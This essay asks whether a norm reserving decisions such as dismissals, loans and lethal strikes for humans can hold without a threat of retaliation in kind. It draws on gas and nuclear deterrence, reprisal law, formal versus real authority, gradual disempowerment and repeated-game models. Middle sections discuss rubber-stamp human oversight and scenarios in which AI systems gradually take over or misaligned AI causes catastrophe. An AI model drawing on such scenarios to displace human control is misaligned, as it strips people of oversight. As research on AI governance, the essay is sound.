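# The missing threat of retaliation behind a norm against delegating authority to AI

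## Norms, retaliation in kind and what it means to delegate authority to AI

Companies and governments now let AI systems make decisions that people used to make, such as whom to dismiss, whom to lend to and which vehicle to attack. Delegating authority to AI means letting an AI system make a decision, either formally or because the person who signs off on it no longer examines it. A norm against such delegation would reserve certain decisions for people, and parts of one already exist. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to intervene in a system's operation and override or disregard its outputs.

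The history of weapons gives one reason to doubt that a norm against delegating authority to AI can hold. A government considering poison gas often had to reckon with an enemy who could use gas in return. A firm that hands its decisions to AI faces no threat as clear as that. If a rival responds by handing over its own decisions, it has copied the firm, and it is hard to see how that punishes the firm. Whether a norm can hold without the threat of retaliation is a question about both deterrence and organisations, and discussing it requires some terms from each field.

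### Norms, taboos and threats

A norm is a shared standard of conduct whose breach people expect others to condemn or punish. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), a study of why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, defines a norm as "a shared expectation about behavior, a standard of right or wrong". Regular behavior without that expectation is not a norm, as when armies leave a weapon unused because it doesn't work.

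A taboo is a norm so strong that hardly anyone considers breaking it, whatever the gain. With an ordinary norm, a government may comply but still work out each time what a breach would bring. In 1955 President Eisenhower could still tell reporters that a country should use its nuclear arms "just exactly as you would use a bullet", but Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* later called their use "practically unthinkable".

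Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening a loss greater than the act's gain. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), give the standard definition, which is to dissuade an adversary from something it would otherwise want to do by threatening unacceptable costs. Whether the threat works depends on the loss the adversary expects. Suppose a gas attack is worth 10 to the attacker, and it would lose 15 from a gas attack in return. If retaliation is certain, the attacker loses more than it gains. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at one half, its expected loss falls to 7.5, which is less than the gain, so the threat no longer deters it.

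Retaliation in kind means answering a forbidden act with the same act, such as using gas against an enemy that has used gas. It is a convenient form of punishment because the victim can carry it out with its own stocks, without a court or an ally. In the Second World War, the two sides warned each other that they would answer gas with gas. Price and Tannenwald report that historians also attribute the restraint in that war to public revulsion, the existing legal ban and the armies' lack of preparation. In several other wars, armies refrained from using gas even though the enemy had none to use in return.

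### The Geneva Protocol and the law of reprisal

The legal ban was the Geneva Protocol, which governments signed on 17 June 1925 and which entered into force in 1928. It prohibits the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war, but it does not prohibit states from making or storing these weapons.

The parties to the Protocol also agreed to be bound "as between themselves". *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) draws two consequences from this phrase. First, the Protocol worked as a contract, so a belligerent who broke it released its opponent, who might then reply with gas. Second, the promise covered only other parties, so a state owed nothing under it to a country that had not joined, a colony or an insurgent group. Many governments made these limits explicit when they joined by entering a reservation, a statement by which a state limits what it accepts. Under the typical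 wording, the Protocol binds the government only towards other parties, and stops binding it towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, break the ban. France's reservation, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative treats as instructive, dates from its ratification in May 1926.

The Geneva Protocol's ban on gas was in effect a promise not to use it first. NTI's reference page, *Geneva Protocol*, calls the protocol a no-first-use agreement and notes that nobody was responsible for verifying compliance. Much of the enforcement came from the threat that each side would retaliate with its own stocks of gas.

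Later treaties dropped the condition. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each state commits itself separately, with the words "never under any circumstances". Zanders counts 146 parties to the Protocol in April 2025 and says most have withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting these treaties. NTI's list, which it stopped updating in April 2026, still had 23 states with reservations, including China, India and the United States. States that have joined the 1993 convention can no longer rely on their reservations to reply with gas, because the convention forbids it whatever the enemy has done.

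A broader body of law on reprisals stood behind the gas rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines a reprisal as a breach of the law of war that is lawful in exceptional cases, because it responds to an enemy's breach and aims to stop it. In July 1863 President Lincoln ordered the execution of one rebel soldier for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war. For a reprisal to be lawful, a government has to establish that the enemy's breach happened, try protests and other means first, take the decision at national level, announce it, and keep the response proportionate. The response need not copy the breach, but an identical one is the easiest to defend as proportionate, since nobody has to weigh one kind of harm against another. To that extent, the law favoured retaliation in kind. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes a response that is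 disproportionate or aimed at civilians as an act of revenge, which international law never permits.

Since 1949 states have banned most such reprisals. The 1949 Geneva Conventions bar reprisals against the wounded, the shipwrecked and prisoners of war, and a 1977 treaty extends the protection to civilians in general. The United States objected that giving up reprisals against civilians would remove a deterrent that protects civilians on all sides, and Britain reserved a right to respond to serious violations.

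The habit of thinking in terms of reciprocity outlasted the legal permission for it. Peeler, in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, argues that the United States gave captured Viet Cong fighters prisoner-of-war status largely out of concern for American prisoners in enemy hands. His essay for the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) borrows a distinction from the political scientist Robert Keohane. Specific reciprocity is a direct exchange in which one side complies because the other does. Diffuse reciprocity is the looser expectation that restraint will be rewarded over time, perhaps with trust or standing among allies or onlookers. Retaliation in kind enforces only specific reciprocity, so a norm without that threat may still be supported by diffuse reciprocity.

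Realists hold that states, having no government above them, act on power and interest, and that norms alone do little to constrain them. In Tannenwald's summary, a realist explains the non-use of nuclear weapons by material facts and treats any norm as a by-product of power and interests that explains nothing further. A realist can likewise argue that the Geneva Protocol held where states had gas stocks to retaliate with, and that its text added little. Price and Tannenwald reject a realist dictum that states ban only useless weapons, because military staffs judged gas useful on many occasions. The variants of realism do not all imply the same thing about AI.

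### Four degrees of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels for AI agents (software that carries out tasks by acting in its environment), based on the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that the level is a design decision, separate from what the system is capable of. Designers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each step. Norms can only govern what people choose, so a norm could apply to an agent's level of autonomy.

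To follow who holds authority, four degrees are enough. A firm that uses AI in deciding on dismissals could adopt any of them.

| Degree | How a dismissal comes about | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system assesses employees; the manager decides whether to dismiss anyone | Nobody loses a job |
| Approval | The system proposes a dismissal, which takes effect only when the manager signs | Nobody loses a job |
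| Veto | The system issues a dismissal, which the manager may stop within two days | The dismissal stands |
| No human part | The system issues dismissals and nobody reviews the individual case | The dismissal stands |

The big step is from approval to veto, because a human's silence then lets the AI's decision go ahead instead of blocking it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a similar shift between two workplaces. In one, staff can question the software's recommendations and a human manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, which may use identical software, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify overriding them.

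Writers on AI often describe human oversight in terms of a loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. A human over the loop takes no part in individual decisions. The distinction matters for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. A soldier decides to switch the weapon on, but no human decides to attack a particular truck. Anyone who claims that a human is in control therefore has to specify which decision the human controls.

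The image of a "human in the loop" can also be abused. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that the phrase is increasingly used to imply safety in systems that do not deserve the description, much as greenwashing implies care for the environment.

### Formal and real authority

A manager working under the approval arrangement might sign all 100 dismissals the system proposes each month without opening a single file. The system is then making the decisions in practice, even though they are formally hers.

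Economists have a pair of terms for this. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority, and they model how the two come apart. A superior informs herself well enough to judge a matter with probability *E*; her subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the option she prefers, worth *B* to her. If she is not informed and the subordinate is, she accepts his proposal, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their aims coincide. Her expected payoff is then

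*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

with *g*(*E*) standing for the effort of informing herself. The subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of all cases. Suppose the manager starts to read one file in twenty, so that *E* is 0.05, and the system has data on every employee, so that *e* is 1. The system then has real authority over 95 dismissals in every 100, although she could overrule any of them.

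As long as α is above zero, even a diligent and sensible manager who knows nothing about a case does better to accept the proposal than to pick an alternative blindly. Overload and urgency both increase the number of cases she knows nothing about. The model concerns people with private interests, which software need not have, but Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park adds that the vendor fixes many of the system's priorities during training, and the firm that buys it can neither see nor renegotiate them. Some of the real authority may therefore end up outside the firm.

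Evidence is mixed on how often human review becomes a formality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), who gave participants a pretrial case file with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate. Participants anchored on it, and in some conditions racial disparities widened. The same work also cites a study by Stevenson (2018), in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back, so real authority can also return to the human. Experience does not guarantee careful review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites evidence that experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when both received higher-quality AI, a pattern known as falling asleep at the wheel.

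These studies mostly concern tools with a narrow task. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, is more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. It argues that an organisation gets the promised automation only to the extent that it relaxes oversight, because proper review takes the time and expertise that the system was supposed to free. This claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but if it is right, the manager saves time only because she signs without proper review, and a firm that restores such review loses much of the saving.

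### What a norm against delegation would forbid

A norm against delegation would forbid letting an AI system make certain kinds of decisions, such as dismissals, prison sentences or lethal attacks. It would rule out leaving humans out of these decisions entirely, and also arrangements in which a human can object but doesn't have to approve. An AI could still give advice, or propose a decision for a human to approve, as long as that person examines the case. Without that condition, a firm could comply by paying someone to sign whatever the AI decided.

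That last condition needs a test. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep only the appearance of control, and proposes checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists more practical steps: reviewers commit to a judgement before seeing the recommendation, give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and have workloads that leave time for thought, while an auditor checks a sample of their agreements for rubber-stamping.

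A norm against using AI at all would be far broader than a norm against delegating authority to it. The broader norm would forbid the manager to read an AI summary of a file even if she then checked the file and rejected the proposal. The norm against delegation allows this. The Geneva Protocol was similarly narrow, banning the use of gas in war but not its manufacture or storage. But violations of the delegation norm are harder to detect. Soldiers usually know when they have been gassed, while an employee cannot tell from a signed letter of dismissal whether anyone read the file.

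Whoever breaks the norm gains a private advantage, such as lower costs or faster decisions, while the harm falls on many others. A rival may respond by matching, that is, by delegating too. Any penalty other than retaliation in kind, such as a fine, liability for damage, exclusion from a market or a trade restriction, is a substitute sanction, and somebody has to impose it. This creates an enforcement problem, because the punisher bears the burden while everyone benefits, so each would rather leave punishment to others. The ban on gas has had the same problem. The American Legion (2013) contrasts the Reagan administration, which played down Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, with President Obama, who treated a later use of chemical weapons as crossing a red line that the world had set. How much the norm mattered depended a good deal on which president was in office.

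## Three views of what the missing deterrent means

People can draw three conclusions from the missing threat of retaliation in kind. One is that a norm against delegating authority to AI will fail. Another is that the norm can still hold, because fines, lawsuits or trade restrictions can deter delegation instead. A third is that no outside threat is needed, because anyone who hands over too many decisions endangers their own power.

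### Why the norm might fail

The pessimistic argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. States have held back from a forbidden weapon where using it would have brought the same weapon down on them.
2. A firm or state that delegates decisions to AI keeps a private gain.
3. A rival that responds by delegating too is imitating the delegator, and the imitation costs the delegator little except its lead.
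4. The harm from delegation falls on many people and arrives late, so the delegator bears little of it.
5. Therefore nothing holds back an actor who considers only its own interest, and the norm will fail.

The claim about weapons relies on a familiar explanation of nuclear restraint. According to Defense Priorities, an American think tank, nuclear war is highly unlikely because everyone expects it to be terrible. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, calls it dangerous to assume that a taboo will deter nuclear use. In *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (2018), Gibbons and Lieber compare nuclear restraint with the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing and conclude that the nuclear norm is much more fragile than most analysts think. If that norm is fragile even with the threat of retaliation behind it, a pessimist can expect less of a norm against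 delegating authority to AI, which has no such threat behind it.

This only partly establishes the premise. Even if retaliation was possible wherever states held back, it may not have been the reason they did. The argument works only if the threat of retaliation caused the restraint and every other disincentive was too weak to do so.

The case for a private gain rests mostly on reasoning about competition. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system trying to seize power. They expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and resource use. A company that insists on strict human oversight would then fall behind competitors that give up control, perhaps until it could no longer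 compete. AI is also easier to expand than a workforce, because a firm can copy a system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also owe their staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, and few equivalent obligations applied to AI systems when the paper appeared in January 2025.

Expectations add to the pressure because firms and workers who think AI will take over a task stop investing in the human skill, leaving fewer people who can do the work or check it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which builds on Kulveit and colleagues, describes the result in public institutions. An institution that sees human judgement as an expensive bottleneck has a rational motive to remove it, and people eventually lose the expertise and standing to contest AI decisions.

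Governments have similar motives. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to lose ground to states that give AI more power. AI could also make administration cheaper and more consistent. The third motive is control, since AI systems that a government has successfully brought under its control do not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders out of conviction. A ruler who wants obedient officials gains from delegation even if every other state abstains, so an agreement among states would not remove this motive.

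Competition may also affect whom firms trade with. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Critch and Russell in which companies prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because the deals go through faster. A firm that waits for a manager's signature would then lose business as well as time. This pressure could begin before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, which may win work because they are more efficient, even if the values reflected in their work drift from those of people working without AI.

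A firm that delegates first loses less of its gain when a competitor matches it than an attacker loses when an enemy retaliates with gas. The attacker suffers casualties it could have avoided by holding back, while the firm loses its lead but keeps its faster decisions. A threat also deters only if the target can escape the punishment by complying. If a competitor would profit from delegating whatever the first firm does, the first firm gains nothing by holding back. Matching can still work as a punishment, depending on how much each firm loses once all of them delegate and how often they face each other.

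The harm from delegating to AI is harder to see than the gain. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and markets serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. States that live on oil revenue, for example, depend less on their citizens and can listen to them less. Other states could come to resemble them if AI takes over enough work. No single firm brings this about. Suppose delegating earns a firm 10 and does harm worth 30, spread equally across 100 firms and households, including that firm. Its share of the harm is 0.3, so it comes out 9.7 ahead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that each transfer of decisions to AI may be reasonable, but that together these transfers weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. A transfer that looks reasonable is unlikely to provoke the outrage that a gas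 attack does.

Legislation might not close the gap. Kulveit and colleagues discuss measures including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI-generated revenue, and cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous or insufficiently accountable. They therefore favour something close to a norm against delegation. But they warn that the more value a measure sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that companies may delegate "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". For example, a company could have a manager sign every dismissal without reading it.

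If only some countries limit AI and give up its economic benefits, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that measures to limit AI's influence will probably be mostly stopgaps, although they may be important steps towards something more robust. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion in favour of replacing people. This puts pressure on the institutions that would have to punish delegation to permit it instead.

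Kulveit and colleagues derive the problem from competition and from the ties between the economy, culture and the state. Weapons taboos and the missing threat of retaliation play no part in their argument. The comparison with weapons adds a reason to think AI competition differs from other dangerous rivalries in which states held back.

Another argument for pessimism hardly depends on retaliation. The National Interest's *AI Weapons Are Here to Stay* argues that states use whatever works on the battlefield, and that taboos form around weapons that don't. Gas is hard to concentrate and aim, and the wind can blow it back over the army that released it. Many people also considered submarines dishonourable, but they were effective and no lasting taboo formed around them. AI weapons will probably be effective too, so the article predicts no taboo against them. This argument rests on only two weapons,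 and Price and Tannenwald found that military staffs often did judge gas useful. If the article is right, though, a threat of retaliation in kind would not save the norm, because navies with submarines could also retaliate in kind and no lasting taboo resulted.

### Replacing retaliation with other penalties

A penalty can deter an offence without resembling it. Courts punish burglary with prison, for example. If unlawful delegation is worth 10 to a firm and a regulator catches one case in four, a fine of 50 has an expected cost of 12.5, which is enough to deter a firm that gains 10. If the regulator catches only one case in ten, the expected cost falls to 5, and the firm does better to delegate and sometimes pay the fine. On this view, detection and the size of the penalty matter more than whether the penalty resembles the offence.

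Substitute sanctions have some practical advantages. The punisher does not need to be a rival or own the forbidden technology, so an agency that uses no AI can fine a bank that does. The agency can raise the fine if the gain from delegation grows. It can also give the bank a reason to restore proper human review by offering to lift a restriction once the bank has done so. A competitor that has responded by reorganising itself around AI has no comparable reason to change back.

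The enforcement problem is easier to solve within a country, where taxpayers can fund an agency to punish violators, but the pessimist's doubts still apply between countries.

### Can retaliation in kind damage a norm?

Those who think other penalties can deter may also argue that retaliation in kind is a poor way to enforce a norm. In *Preserving the nuclear taboo after a nuclear first-use event* (*Nonproliferation Review*, 2022), Doyle argues that a nuclear reprisal could not preserve the nuclear taboo if a country broke it.

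Doyle distinguishes deterrence, in which a government refrains from using nuclear weapons because it fears retaliation, from the taboo, in which it refrains because it regards their use as abhorrent. Suppose North Korea attacked American bases in East Asia with nuclear weapons, and American nuclear strikes persuaded it not to do so again. North Korea's leaders would be holding back out of fear of more strikes. The reprisal might have restored deterrence, but it would have given nobody a moral reason to refrain, and it would have confirmed that nuclear weapons have a proper place in a country's security policy. Doyle therefore recommends responding with diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures.

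*Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use* (Hahn, Scouras and colleagues, 2020) records an expert workshop at which Doyle explained his reasoning. "One does not preserve a taboo by engaging in the behavior it prohibits," he wrote in his summary. He applied this to five maxims that the political scientist Joseph Nye had proposed in 1986, including one against ever treating nuclear weapons as normal weapons. Doyle concluded that the maxims were inconsistent with the taboo because they allow a limited nuclear strike to restore deterrence. He considered a nuclear reprisal an even worse violation than North Korea's first strike.

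Frank Sauer, another speaker, explained why the reply could matter more than the breach. In his view, a norm erodes when others start to dispute its validity, not when somebody breaks it. The chemical attacks in Syria broke the taboo on chemical weapons, yet the international reaction suggested it was not eroding. If the United States answered a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons when it had workable alternatives, it would signal that using them was thinkable again, even for "civilized nations". Sauer described his reasoning as speculative. He also had little doubt that President Trump, then in office, would choose a nuclear reply if his advisers offered one.

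Tannenwald and Sauer disagreed about how the nuclear taboo and the threat of retaliation affect each other. Tannenwald argued that the taboo has reinforced deterrence between nuclear-armed states. Sauer thought that it weakens deterrence, because people who regard nuclear use as unacceptable find it harder to threaten it. If Tannenwald is right, the taboo and deterrence worked together, and a norm against delegating authority to AI lacks useful support because it has no threat of retaliation behind it. The norm loses less from that absence if Sauer is right, since the taboo and deterrence were then partly in conflict.

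Some participants challenged Doyle's conclusion. The group could not rule out that a nuclear reply would restore the taboo by causing horror and fear. Hahn and colleagues add that many participants accepted too readily that nobody can support a taboo by violating it. A taboo might need an occasional violation to remind people why it exists, although the first attack would presumably be enough of a reminder. One participant proposed a massive nuclear reprisal, after which the United States would join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Another disagreed, citing chemical weapons and arguing that no data show that a response in kind is necessary to restore a norm.

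Workshop participants also considered four scenarios of a North Korean attack. In three, they expected the United States to respond without nuclear weapons. In the fourth, an attack with five nuclear weapons on targets in Japan, South Korea and Guam, they expected both nuclear and conventional strikes. They thought a purely conventional invasion with United Nations approval would do less damage to the taboo. Hahn and colleagues caution that the selection of participants may have biased these answers, and that the group assumed without justification that conventional forces would be effective and quick enough. The caution about effectiveness also applies to fines and trade restrictions, which have to hurt the violator even if they leave the norm's logic intact.

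Doyle's reasoning applies to AI when retaliation means matching the violation. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide on loans, and its competitors respond by doing the same. Their response barely punishes the bank and makes delegation standard practice in banking. On this account, defenders of the norm lose little by giving up the threat to match, because carrying it out would undermine the norm anyway.

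Doyle's argument does not show that a new norm could take hold without deterrence, because he is writing about how to preserve an existing taboo that nuclear deterrence has accompanied for decades. Sauer's account of erosion also gives defenders of a norm on AI some cause for worry. A firm that delegates decisions to AI can openly defend the practice as good management, which disputes the norm instead of merely breaking it.

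Jeffrey Lantis, who also spoke at the workshop, was more hopeful. He argued that a norm can survive a violation even if nobody responds in kind, provided it belongs to a cluster of related norms and institutions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon-free zones and safeguards on launching weapons all support the nuclear taboo. A duty to give reasons for decisions, for example, could similarly support a norm against delegation if enough governments imposed one.

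Fines and nuclear reprisals share a weakness, since both work through fear. A firm that keeps its human reviewers only to avoid a fine may dismiss them when inspections stop. Constructivists, who hold that norms shape how actors see their interests, would reply that a firm's aims can change after years under a norm.

### Why delegators might restrain themselves

Another reply to the pessimist is that delegation is risky for whoever delegates. An army that released gas risked the wind blowing it back onto its own troops, and a ruler or chief executive who hands decisions to AI may lose control of the organisation. If that risk is large enough, leaders have a self-interested reason to hold back even when nobody threatens to punish them.

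Economic theory gives this some support. Park draws on work showing that delegation saves a manager's attention but becomes risky when the agent has different aims and is hard to monitor. Park also cites a 2002 paper by Dessein, which concluded that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the manager's. A manager who cannot tell whether an AI system shares her aims therefore has her own reason to keep the decision.

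The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, applies a similar idea to the most powerful people in the world. Its author points out that a few dozen people control the dominant states and the leading AI companies, and asks why they would compete so hard that they lost their own power. He assumes here that AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what the people it serves want.

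Tom thinks these people could coordinate. There are few of them, governments can regulate companies, and the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, which allows stable cooperation. Truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were heading for disaster. Because the loss of power would be gradual, they could see it happening and respond. If everyone, including the people at the top, stood to lose all influence, they would have an enormous incentive to stop.

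He also distinguishes between delegating decisions and giving up power. An owner can let AI run her business unsupervised and still keep the profits, and competition gives her no reason to let the AI own it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority, so dependence on AI does not have to end in disempowerment. Tom even says that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. A leader who avoids delegating to an untrustworthy system out of self-interest may therefore have the same reason to delegate to a trustworthy one.

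This limits how far self-interest can support the norm. A chief executive who fears for her own position has reason to keep control of strategy, but not to make sure that a human reads each employee's file before a dismissal. Tom expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He can imagine every human losing power even if alignment is solved, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. So leaders acting in their own interest may avoid delegation that threatens them but still allow delegation that harms their employees or citizens.

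Leaders may also fail to notice that they are losing authority, because they can keep formal authority after losing real authority. Park points out that contracts cannot cover every situation in advance, so much depends on who decides the unforeseen cases. A leader who hands those decisions to an AI system may give up more than she intended.

In the comments on Tom's post, a commenter who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that formal power will keep translating into real power. Many things in the United Kingdom still happen in the name of the King, who has little say in them. The same commenter adds that people nominally in charge of a state or large corporation often serve the institution more than they control it. Another commenter objects that British kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I resisted Parliament and was beheaded, and later monarchs gave way with such examples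 in mind. That history supports Tom's claim that rulers notice when they are losing power and resist, but it also shows that resistance can fail.

A co-author of the paper raises a different problem in the comments, which is that leaders may care more about the near future. Someone might accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over. If enough people did, others would have to follow or lose their influence in the meantime. The co-author also notes that leaders who want to cooperate must still agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously correct.

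Tom also tries to make the strongest case against his own position. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and hundreds of people who would have to agree, many of whom have adopted ideologies on which nothing important is being lost. Their AI systems cannot easily help, because one country's system would have to inspect the training data and code of another's to verify that it will keep a promise, and the second country refuses for fear of exposing its secrets. Tom finds this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks power will be concentrated enough to make coordination easier. His case therefore depends on how many people would have to agree.

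### Where the three views disagree

Whether the prospect of imitation deters a bank from delegating to AI depends largely on how banks fare once all of them have delegated. If every bank ends up worse off than it was with human decision-makers, the first to delegate has a reason to fear imitation, provided that the others would otherwise have held back. If every bank is still better off, imitation will not deter any of them.

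The best historical test of the claim that restraint requires retaliation in kind is a case in which a state had a useful weapon, faced an enemy who could not answer with the same one, and still did not use it. One clear case would show that something else can restrain a state, though not that the same thing would work for AI. If states have only ever given up weapons they had little use for, The National Interest's explanation looks better.

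A regulator can fine a firm within its jurisdiction, but nobody has comparable power over a large state. A government that relies on AI for its own administration may also be reluctant to punish others for doing the same. A norm against delegating authority to AI could therefore hold among firms but fail among states.

Whether self-interest makes leaders careful depends partly on timing. They have good reason to be careful if they can see that they are losing control and can still reverse it, but much less if they expect the harm to come after they leave office.

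## When matching a rival's delegation works as a punishment

The prospect that rivals will do the same can deter a bank from letting an AI system decide on loans, but only if banks do worse when all of them delegate than when none do. The size of the loss needed to deter them depends on how much the banks care about the future, how soon they notice that one of them has delegated, and how many banks there are.

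### Two rivals that meet every year

Suppose two banks decide every year whether people or an AI system will settle loan applications. What a bank earns depends on both decisions:

| | Rival holds back | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Bank holds back | *R* | *S* |
| Bank delegates | *T* | *P* |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma if *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. A bank earns more that year by delegating, whatever its rival does, but both banks earn less when both delegate than when neither does. If the banks chose only once, both would delegate.

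When they choose every year, each can make its decision depend on what the other has done. A simple strategy is to hold back until the rival delegates and then to delegate for ever. Game theorists call it grim trigger, and the textbook chapter *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* examines when two players who both use such a strategy have no reason to depart from it. The answer depends on δ (delta), the weight a bank gives to next year's earnings compared with this year's, which lies between 0 and 1. A bank that always holds back earns

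*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

A bank that delegates now earns *T* this year and *P* in every later year, because its rival matches it:

*T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as profitable if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The fraction is the bank's private gain from delegating alone, divided by the drop in its earnings once its rival matches it. Matching therefore deters a bank that cares enough about the future, provided that mutual delegation leaves it worse off than mutual restraint.

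The threat is also credible. Once the rival has started to delegate for good, a bank earns *P* by delegating and only *S* by holding back, so it gains by carrying out the threat. By contrast, a government that has just suffered a nuclear attack may gain much less by launching its own weapons. The threat can still deter the rival even though the rival would profit from delegating anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma, both banks could profit this year by delegating, but each holds back because the other would respond.

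How well this works depends on the payoffs. For two nuclear-armed states, let a successful first use be worth 4, continued peace 3 and nuclear war −100. The required weight is 1/104, or about 0.01, so even a government that cared very little about the next period would hold back. Suppose instead that a bank earns 5 by delegating alone, 3 if neither delegates and 2.5 if both do. The required weight is then 2/2.5, or 0.8. The two examples can use different units because multiplying all of one side's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the required weight.

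A weight of 0.8 is high but possible. A bank might value next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's and see a one in ten chance that the rivalry will end before then, for example through a takeover. Its δ is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is just enough to keep it from delegating. Suppose its chief executive values next year's profit the same way, but has a one in four chance of leaving within the year and ignores what happens after she goes. Her δ is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, so she would delegate.

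In another version of the example, each bank earns 3.5 when both delegate. *P* is now higher than *R*, and the fraction is 2/1.5, so no δ between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because both banks prefer mutual delegation to mutual restraint. A threat to match the first bank's delegation would therefore not deter it.

*P* includes only the banks' own gains and losses. If careless automated decisions hurt borrowers but not the banks, *P* can be above *R* even when delegation does more harm than good. Matching can therefore help support a norm that protects delegators from each other, such as one against an automated price war. It does little for a norm that protects employees or borrowers from delegators, unless the employees or borrowers can impose losses on the delegators by leaving or suing.

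### Hidden breaches and doubts about the rival

The calculation so far assumes that the rival notices a breach within a year. A bank that has its staff sign every AI recommendation unread may escape notice for much longer. If the breach stays hidden for *k* years, the bank earns *T* in each of them and *P* only afterwards. Holding back is then worthwhile if

δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

so δ has to reach the *k*-th root of the fraction. When *k* is 4, the requirement in the banking example rises from 0.8 to about 0.95.

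| Case | *T* | *R* | *P* | Lowest δ if noticed after 1 period | After 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | 4 | 3 | −100 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Delegation, large common loss | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Delegation, small common loss | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Delegation, common gain | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | None | None |

Slow detection hardly matters for nuclear weapons, since nobody can conceal a nuclear attack for four years, and the threat of retaliation would deter most governments even if somebody could. For delegation with a small common loss, the threat would not deter most firms if detection took four years. An audit that reveals whether reviewers read the files could therefore strengthen deterrence even if the auditor could not punish anyone.

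Uncertainty about the rival also raises the minimum δ. Suppose a bank thinks its rival is equally likely to use grim trigger or to delegate from the start, and that a bank holding back alone earns 1. If the bank holds back now, it risks earning 1 for a year while its rival takes the lead. With the payoffs 5, 3 and 2.5, holding back is worth that risk only if δ is at least 0.875, up from 0.8 when the bank was sure its rival would use grim trigger.

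Experiments support the idea that cooperation requires a minimum δ. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In some versions, cooperation could not be an equilibrium, meaning that somebody would always gain by departing from it. Participants in those versions cooperated less as they gained experience, until they rarely did. The same economists' survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), covers many such experiments and finds cooperation more likely where it can be an equilibrium. But permanent mutual delegation is also an equilibrium at any δ, so a high δ makes it possible for the banks to hold back but doesn't guarantee that they will.

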